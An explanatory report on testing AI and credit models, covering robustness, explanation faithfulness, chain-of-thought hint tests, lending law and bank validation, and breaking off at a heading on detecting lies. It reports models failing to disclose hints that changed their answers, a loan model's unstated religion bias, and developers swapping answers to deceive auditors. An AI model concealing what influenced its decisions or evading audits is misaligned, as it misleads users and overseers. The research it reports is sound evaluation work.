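The leaderboard now looks mostly like a record of past work. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across the leaderboard's four lists, none from after 2024. Bunzel also found that their accuracy on unaltered images was lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the list. Papers on robust models rarely include this comparison, so a buyer usually cannot tell from them how much the protection reduces everyday accuracy.

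### Rephrased prompts and repeated runs

A simpler question for language models is whether they give the same answer when a user rewords a request. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model rewrite questions on facts and mathematics, filtered out rewrites that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models up to 23% of questions were marked differently. Most of these models are now old, so current ones may be more consistent.

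An average can hide such changes because they cancel out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 9 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls by only one point, to 79%, but 19 people would have got a different result by phrasing their question differently. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore reports the best and worst accuracy across phrasings alongside the usual score.

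In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They reworded instructions, made tools fail, and changed formats, such as the way dates were written or the order of fields in a database reply. For each change, they divided the new accuracy by the original and capped the result at 1. In the example above, this ratio would be 79/80, or 0.99, so it would not reflect most of the instability that Faghih and colleagues found.

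Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task several times and calculated consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10 gets 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. An agent that always fails gets 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. They found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases. None of these tests covers models that behave differently because they detect a test.

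### Who chooses the conditions

Builders usually test a system under the conditions they had in mind when they built it. Epic trained its first sepsis model to predict billing codes and then judged it by billing codes. Researchers who built defences for image classifiers also ran the searches for inputs that would defeat them. Both could get flattering results without being dishonest. A builder also has a strong reason to look for a mistake in the test after a bad result, but can simply publish a good one.

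Researchers also choose the conditions of their own tests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which examines how language models decide what to deal with first, tested whether rewording its questions changed the results. The reworded questions had to keep the two options in their original order. The paper concludes that the results held for these rewordings but might not hold for others, which is a useful limit for any builder to state.

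Builders can object that outsiders choose conditions that never arise, and this is a serious objection to worst-case accuracy. An attacker must be able to alter the image to exploit the weakness, and AutoAttack's strongest searches also require white-box access. For a hospital whose scans go straight from the scanner to a classifier, a new scanner is probably a greater risk than an attack. The ordinary classifier's worst-case score of zero is no reason to stop using it there.

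Unnatural wording can likewise make a language model look worse than it is. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that many apparent errors on multiple-choice tests came from the wording of the answers rather than a lack of knowledge.

But the objection does not apply to the retest of the image defences, because Croce and Hein kept to the limits on δ set in the original papers and only searched harder. It also has little force for Epic's first model, because the Michigan patients were real and only the alarm threshold was hypothetical.

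Hospitals can avoid much of this dispute by running a sepsis model silently on their own patients before they switch on the alarm, which ensures that the test conditions are realistic. They should set the definition of sepsis, the cut-off time for scores and the alarm threshold before they see the results, and Epic could object to any of these choices at that stage.

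## Tests of whether an explanation is true

A hospital can check a sepsis alarm against what later happened to the patient, but testers of an explanation have no such record, because nobody knows in advance why a complicated model gave the score it did. They have to test it indirectly, by changing the model or its inputs and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were true.

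### Shapley values

Shapley values are a common way to explain a single score. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a lender's model predicts each applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.52. The baseline is the average applicant's risk, 0.40. One applicant with a low income and high debts scores 0.70 and is refused. To divide the extra 0.30 between income and debt, the lender runs the model four times, once for each combination of the applicant's own figures and average ones.

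| Figures taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.55 |
| Debt only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If the lender adds income first, income raises the risk by 0.15 and debt then raises it by another 0.15. If it adds debt first, debt raises the risk by 0.10 and income by 0.20. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

income: (0.15 + 0.20)/2 = 0.175
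debt: (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125

The two values add up to 0.30, which is the whole difference from the baseline. A model with more inputs needs many more runs, because n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten inputs have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion, so widely used tools such as SHAP estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly.

The refused applicant learns that, compared with an average applicant, income counted for more than debt in this decision. The applicant cannot use these values to work out what would have happened with a better income. Subtracting income's 0.175 from the risk of 0.70 leaves 0.525, which is still a refusal, but the table shows that with an average income the same applicant would have had a risk of 0.50, and the lender would have approved the loan. The two figures differ because low income and high debt together add 0.05 more than the sum of their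 separate effects, and the method splits that 0.05 between them.

The values also describe only the model, so they cannot show whether low income makes people default or whether the lender should use income in its decisions.

### Scrambling the model

In image classification, the explanation is usually a heat map marking the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the classifier's score. Researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible.

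Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. They replaced the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned remained. After each step they made a new heat map of the same image and measured how closely it resembled the original map.

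| Method | Heat map after scrambling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Passed |
| GradCAM | Changed | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Stayed the same | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Stayed the same | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient times input | Looked similar, but pixels that had counted for the answer often now counted against it | Mixed |

A network with random weights cannot distinguish a bird from a bus. If randomising the weights leaves the heat map of a bird unchanged, the map cannot show how the trained network recognised the bird. An engineer who used Guided Backprop to look for a fault in the network would see the same picture whether or not the fault was there.

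Adebayo and colleagues also made images with an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. These images looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. The heat maps looked sensible because they traced the bird, and viewers naturally assumed that the network had relied on the bird.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of each handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. They point out that if a hospital assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the heat maps stayed the same, the maps had never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

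Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a saliency map is a true explanation, since a map computed from the weights by any arbitrary rule would also change when the weights did. Failing is not quite conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. When a photo contains a single object, every method has the same thing to highlight, so the paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed the test.

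This partly defends Guided Backprop, but a user with ordinary photos still could not tell a trained network from a scrambled one by its maps. A sensible tester would run the check on the kind of image the system will process. Guided Backprop may fail because it discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that do not alter gradients, including a version of SHAP, did respond to scrambling. Researchers still use the test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

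### Removal, stability and agreement

A removal test needs no access to the model's weights. The tester replaces the input that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value and measures how much the score changes. For the refused applicant, replacing income with the average lowers the risk score by 0.20, and replacing debt with the average lowers it by 0.15, so the explanation ranked income and debt in the correct order.

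Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a missed payment or a bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the refusal in place, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both reverses the refusal, which shows that they did matter. Shapley values would give each half the credit.

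Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. A grey square covering part of a photo may confuse a classifier because the model has not seen such images, whether or not the covered part mattered. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) describe a remedy called Remove and Retrain, in which the tester retrains the model without the removed inputs. They add that people often use explanation tools without access to the model, and so cannot retrain it.

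Stability tests make a small change to the input and compare the explanations. If an applicant's income changes from $30,000 to $30,100 and the predicted risk stays at 0.70, but the main reason switches from income to debt, at least one of the explanations is suspect. The tester also has to check the score, because if the model has a sharp threshold at $30,050, the reasons for its score really would differ on either side. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because a tool that gave "income" as the main reason for every applicant would also pass the test.

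Testers can also run several explanation tools and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 US data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one tool, and 21 had often seen tools disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal where the tools disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

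The data scientists mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score. The researchers turned these criteria into measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If each lists five and they share three, their agreement is 0.6. The six tools tested often disagreed across four datasets and several kinds of model.

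In a separate survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite tool, or did not know how to choose. A company could therefore give a customer whichever explanation it preferred without breaking any professional norm.

Agreement between explanation tools would not prove that an explanation is true. Guided GradCAM is partly built from Guided Backprop, so the two can easily agree and both be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model so that explanation tools agree about it more. This may be useful, but it means developers can produce agreement deliberately. A developer can also design a model so that explanation tools make its biased decisions look unbiased.

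### Whether people decide better

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone. To find out whether it helps, a tester gives the same cases to two groups of loan officers, shows the explanation to only one group, and compares how many correct decisions each group makes. The cases have to include some that the model gets wrong.

Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, the officers follow it on 70 of those 80 and overrule it on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong, so they make 82 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow it on 78 of the 80 but overrule it on only 4 of the 20. They still make 82 correct decisions, but they catch a third as many of the model's mistakes. A tester who only asked the officers whether the explanations were helpful would probably miss this and report a success.

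Krishna and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' errors. They also cite a study by Kaur and others, who found that even data scientists did not understand explanation tools well.

### Language models that give their own reasons

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which makes a false explanation easy to believe. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually test this reasoning by planting a hint:

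1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. They keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning admits that the hint had an influence.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, mentioned the influence of a professor's hint 59% of the time. A model from the same company without that training did so 7% of the time. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. Models also switch answers by chance in roughly 1% to 5% of cases, so some apparent concealment may be noise.

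Chua and Evans suggest that training explains part of the difference. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were right, while developers usually train ordinary models on ratings of the whole response. Chua and Evans tested this idea indirectly by having GPT-4o rate pairs of responses, and it strongly preferred the ones that left out the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are public, using six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size. Models acknowledged hints most often (79.4%) when the hint suggested rule-breaking, such as an answer key obtained without permission, and least often (35.5%) when the hint was that they had given the same answer before.

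These figures depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young used one language model as the main judge, and a second method that combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models. The second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It also moved the model Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%).

Users who read only a model's final answer may learn much less about what influenced it than the testers did. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers.

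*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) turns the removal test into a remedy by deleting a hint that the explanation does not credit and having the model answer again. The paper proves that if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the score on the hint test becomes 100%, because a hint can no longer change an answer without appearing in the explanation. The method works when the hint is a sentence that somebody can delete, but an applicant's age is harder to remove from a CV, because thirty years of listed jobs would still suggest it.

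Planted hints are also artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models fail to mention when they decide on loans, job applications and university admissions. Their software had a language model suggest facts that might matter, then added or removed each one and compared the decisions, much as researchers swap names on résumés. The software flagged a fact if changing it shifted decisions by more than chance and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

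In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanation for rejecting one was that the debt was too high for the income, and its explanation for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same debt. A reviewer who read either explanation alone would find nothing wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues needed the pairs to expose the bias, so a test of explanations can also be a bias test.

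*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its reasoning for the two was usually almost as similar as when the answers matched. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable.

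### What the law requires

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the federal rule, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids omitting a principal one. This is a modest requirement of faithfulness, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can cite "length of residence" without telling the applicant whether it was too short.

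The rule also lets lenders choose their baseline, so they may compare an applicant with everyone who applied or with those who barely passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for debt, where more points are better.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for debt | Applicant's shortfall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 30 | 20 on income, 15 on debt | Income |
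| Applicants who only just passed | 28 | 27 | 8 on income, 12 on debt | Debt |

Both letters would be acceptable. The second is probably more useful to someone who wants to pass next time. A Shapley value depends on the same choice of baseline.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a model's complexity does not excuse inaccurate reasons for an adverse credit decision. It also stated that explanation tools only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025 along with 66 other documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency did not question the content of any of them in that notice. The withdrawal did not change the Equal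 Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions.

European law requires more. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this account did not match the actual assessment.

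The Court of Justice held that people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the customer's result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. Nor would complexity excuse the company from explaining.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The refused loan applicant, for example, might be told that an average income would have lowered the risk to 0.50 and led to approval. This is more useful than a Shapley value of 0.175, and a tester can check it by running the model once.

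An expert appointed by the Austrian court had also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose other people's scores, so that the customer could verify her own. If a company objects that such information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires the company to give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A regulator or judge may therefore have the evidence to test an explanation when the customer does not, but will probably need an expert to do it.

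### Who can run which test

Only someone with access to the model can scramble its weights. A lender that buys its model usually lacks that access, so the seller has to run the test or let an auditor run it. Shuffling the labels also requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. The seller probably chose the explanation tool and would rather not replace it, so a buyer should ask for the measurements and the heat maps from the scrambled model as well as the verdict.

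Removal tests need only queries to the model, so they suit a lender, a regulator or an outside auditor. An auditor could take 200 refused applications, replace the factor that each refusal letter gives as the main reason with a typical value, and record how far the predicted risk falls. The auditor would then do the same with a factor that the letters never mention, such as postcode. If replacing the stated factors lowers the predicted risk by 0.02 on average and replacing postcode lowers it by 0.15, the letters are misleading, whichever tool produced them. A refused applicant could not run this test, because the lender gives only one decision per application. Hint tests also need only queries, but the tester has to see the model's reasoning, which not every company shows.

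User studies need the people affected, including the loan officers who act on a score and the applicants who receive letters explaining a refusal. The lender can reach both groups because it employs the officers and has the applicants' addresses. An outside firm can recruit stand-ins, but a student paid to imagine being refused a loan will probably read the letter less carefully than an applicant who needs the money.

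## Banks keep an independent testing team inside the firm

Large banks usually keep a separate team of validators who test the credit models their colleagues build, both before the bank relies on a model and at intervals afterwards. This is internal independent review, and banks have practised it for longer than most industries.

SR 11-7 was the main US text on the subject for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter and looser text.

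### Effective challenge and the three lines

SR 11-7 rested on the principle of "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's covering letter defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". At the lender, a validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentives, and one who cannot follow the code lacks competence. A validator has no influence if the head of lending can launch the model whatever the validator finds.

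The 2011 guidance went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Developers could still do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work, and banks were to judge independence by actions and outcomes as well as by the organisation chart.

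Many companies divide risk management into three "lines", and validators belong to the second. The first line is the business itself, which at the lender includes the model team and the loan officers. The second is the risk function, which sets limits and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which usually reports to a committee of the board. Auditors check whether the validators did their work properly and whether the business followed the rules, but they do not validate the model again.

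### How a validation works

Suppose the lender is a bank and its model team has built a new version of the credit model. The bank first decides how much scrutiny the model needs. The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* bases this on how much business the model affects, its purpose, and how complex and uncertain it is. If the model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and monitor its performance.

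The validators then check whether the model's concept is sound, including why the team chose these inputs and whether the data suit the purpose. The lender's records show repayment only for people it approved, so a model trained on those records may be unreliable for the kind of applicant the lender used to refuse. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others.

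Developers have already tested the model on applicants it had not seen and on applicants from a later period. Validators review those tests and usually run more, for example with different assumptions or after checking the data for errors. Their work resembles the external validation of the sepsis alarm, except that they work for the bank.

Once loans have had time to go wrong, validators can compare forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and 130 defaulted instead of the expected 100. If defaults were independent, the number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

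√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

The excess of 30 is more than three standard deviations, and if defaults were independent, chance alone would produce one that large only about 0.1% of the time. In practice, a recession or a factory closure affects many borrowers at once. The validators would therefore have to work out whether the model was wrong from the start or conditions had changed, since only the first is a fault in the original design.

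Validators can also approve a model with limits, such as using it only for loans below $20,000. The agencies accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but suggest restricting its use or monitoring it more closely until then. After launch, the bank watches for changes in its products, customers and markets. It may adjust the model's output by hand while the developers work on a fix.

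Senior management and the board receive reports on this work. Under SR 11-7, directors were supposed to know whether the bank's overall model risk was within the limits they had set, which requires a summary of the worst problems rather than each validation report.

Many banks buy models from sellers who may withhold the code, data or method. The agencies still consider it sound practice to validate these models, using the bank's own staff or outsiders. Without the withheld information, the validators may have to rely mainly on comparing a model's forecasts with what happened to the bank's own customers.

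### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty risk model less than a year after SR 11-7 was issued. The bank's Chief Investment Office had built up a large position in credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether borrowers default. The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the loss in March 2013.

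The model estimated value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days (5% in JPMorgan's case). In January 2012 the office was over its limit. It then switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their risk.

The analyst who wrote the model worked for the traders rather than the risk managers, and had never built a value-at-risk model before. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which quotes the Senate report, adds that he was "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure", and that none of this broke the bank's policy. The model had untested components, and someone had to load key trading data by hand every day.

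JPMorgan had an independent review group, which approved the model. The bank's investigation, published in January 2013, found that the reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results that the Chief Investment Office supplied. They required only limited comparison with past results. They knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, but the office never finished doing so. The investigation also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the office. The analyst had asked for more help but had not received enough.

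In one simple error, the spreadsheet measured how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved every movement calculated this way. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%.

A fuller comparison with past results would probably have exposed an error of this size. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 5% value at risk on 12 or 13 days. If the estimate were half the correct figure, and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed it on about 51 days. The real effect was smaller because the error affected only part of the calculation. The reviewers could still have run this test before approving the model.

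Other checks failed too. The London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, and approval for the change in risk measurement went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The OCC received reports showing the breaches, but its officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they thought riskier.

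The model was only one cause of the loss. The traders chose the positions, and managers pressed them to understate the losses by some $660 million. But the model's lower risk figure brought the office back under its limit just when the limit should have stopped it. The reviewers were formally independent, but they lacked the time, the test results and probably the standing to reject a model that an important part of the bank badly wanted. How often validators at other banks reject models is unknown, because banks don't publish the ones they reject.

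### What changed in April 2026

The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge. Validators still need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing to bring about changes. But under the new text, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick reads this as a notable shift away from the old text's detail on reporting lines, pay and authority.

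JPMorgan's failure partly supports the agencies. Its review group was separate from the traders, but this did not help because the review was poor. However, pressure may have made the reviewers less thorough, and rules about pay and authority exist to help people resist it. The new text lists conflicting incentives between developers and validators as something to manage, but lets each bank decide how.

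The governance section contains no duties for the board. Orrick notes that the agencies replaced detailed expectations for directors and senior managers, and an annual policy review, with general principles such as clear accountability. Internal audit still judges whether the work is rigorous in banks that use it for this purpose.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, sets out three further limits:

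- The agencies expect the text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on models.
- It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. Older kinds of machine learning remain covered.
- Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

Despite the last limit, the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism, which seems to leave examiners slightly more discretion.

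The case for loosening the rules is strongest at small banks, because a bank with six simple models does not need the same controls as one with thousands. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than its drafters intended, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks need not validate their models every year. But the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, had called SR 11-7 an effective foundation that needed clarifying for AI.

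The promise of no criticism probably weakens validators at large banks, where the promise is harder to justify. A validator who wanted to delay a launch could once warn the head of lending that examiners would object. Now the validator has to rely more on colleagues' goodwill, or persuade colleagues that the model will lose money.

### Generative and agentic AI

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" how banks use AI and manage its risks, but they had apparently not published that request by early December 2026. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers had to work out for themselves how to handle AI agents.

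Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the administration's new term. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation", and that a bank may rank risk by what a system can do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Ranking risk this way is sensible,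 but the April text leaves a gap because it does not count simple rule-following software as a model.

The November framework also imposes no duties on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a board "may" do, such as naming accountable executives and receiving information about important uses. A bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans therefore knows roughly what examiners might ask, but no US guidance on model risk requires it to have an independent team test the model. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

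Britain and Canada have kept firmer expectations. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, makes independent validation one of five principles for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The board must approve the bank's approach, and a named senior manager is accountable for it. Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and expressly counts AI and machine learning as models. Neither excludes generative AI, so a bank that uses the same chatbot in London and New York could be expected to validate it only in London.

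### Where the fair-lending tests sit

Bank validation covers robustness best, at least against ordinary changes in the data. Banks can detect distribution shift by testing a model on later periods, comparing its forecasts with outcomes and monitoring it after launch. The April text does not discuss deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, a risk that banks usually leave to their fraud and security teams.

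The text gives explainability less attention. It mentions interpretability once, as a way to judge a model's design, and does not require banks to check whether the reasons in a refusal letter are true. That requirement comes from credit law.

The agencies' guidance does not cover bias. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which in practice means consequences for the bank. The lender's validators could approve its original model without anyone calculating the impact ratio of 0.70. In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, whose appendix covered compliance as well as financial soundness.

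Banks usually test for bias in a separate fair-lending team within the compliance or legal department. The team compares approval rates and prices between groups, checks whether differences in income or debt account for the gaps, and may look for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Lawyers often direct the work so that the bank can keep it confidential, which also makes it harder for the validators to learn from the results. Legal pressure to do this work was falling even before the consumer bureau's 2026 rule, since the OCC told its examiners in 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact.

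The fair-lending team's own methods also need validating. US lenders must collect race and sex from mortgage applicants, but the law generally forbids them to ask for this information on most other consumer loans. Banks therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, and wrong estimates can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one. The validators could measure those errors by running the same method on the bank's mortgage applicants and comparing the estimates with the answers the bank already has.

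## An experiment on how much access an outside tester needs

A bank's validators can ask colleagues for a model's code, its training data and years of repayment records. An outside tester has to negotiate for each of these, and companies are especially reluctant to let outsiders look inside a model because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examined how much these limits on access matter by simulating auditors with different resources and measuring how well each performed.

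### How the experiment worked

Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained to do one audit task. They varied three resources:

- **Access.** A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of hidden layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. With the least access, the probe received only the tested model's answers. With more, it also received the score behind each answer, then the last hidden layer, and so on back towards the input.
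- **Data.** This was the number of queries to the tested model or, for language models, the number of recorded conversations.
- **Computing power.** This was the size of the probe, which ranged from about 500 adjustable numbers to 200,000.

Goyal and colleagues trained probes 64 times at each combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time, and scored them on cases that were not in the training data. If two combinations score equally well, one resource can replace another. A company that refuses to show its model's layers could then offer more queries instead.

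Training a probe requires knowing the right answers, such as the true size of a bias or which replies were lies. Real auditors do not have these answers, so they could not use this method themselves, but the experiment is a guide to what they should ask for.

### Estimating a bias gap

The first task was to estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates, which for the lender is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers for which this difference varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries per classifier, half from each group, and they measured how far its estimates were from the true difference on average.

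| Change | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|
| More queries, for probes of 10,000 numbers or more | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to the classifier's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. The number of answers limits how accurate the estimate can be. With four queries, two per group, an auditor who counted approvals could report only a gap of 0, 0.5 or 1. Access to the hidden layers might reveal how the model would treat untested applicants, but another fifty queries would show this directly.

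The result for computing power has limited relevance to real audits. The probe had to learn from examples how to extract a gap from thousands of numbers, and the smallest probes had layers only one or two units wide. A real auditor can subtract one selection rate from another, which takes very little computing power.

The classifiers were also much simpler than a commercial credit model. They had five inputs, including the person's group, and the data were synthetic. The charts behind these figures show the best of the 64 runs, which a real auditor could not identify without already knowing the true gap. These limitations don't seriously weaken the main finding, because the reason a model's answers are enough to estimate bias applies to models of any size.

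### Spotting swapped answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query about one input with the model's response to a different one, and the probe had to tell which responses were genuine. For the lender, this would mean answering a query about a rejected applicant with the result for a similar applicant whom the model had approved. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They chose each substitute response to give the opposite answer with similar confidence, so that it would not stand out.

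They scored the probes by AUROC, as in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that a probe gives a false response a higher suspicion score than an honest one. When the auditor had only the answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. "Approved" is a believable answer for almost anyone unless the auditor already knows how the model decides.

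Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the score behind the answer added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and so retains details about the applicant that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped.

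Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access would still have missed many swaps. Careless swaps are much easier to catch. When the researchers took the nearest input with the opposite answer, the substitutes tended to lie close to the model's cut-off, and the score alone was enough to detect them almost every time.

The experiment did not cover a more thorough kind of cheating, in which a developer runs a second, fairer model for the auditor and uses the original on customers. Every layer of the second model would match the query, because that model would really be producing the responses. Access to internals only helps against this if the auditor can also confirm that the model under test is the one in use.

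### Detecting lies by language models

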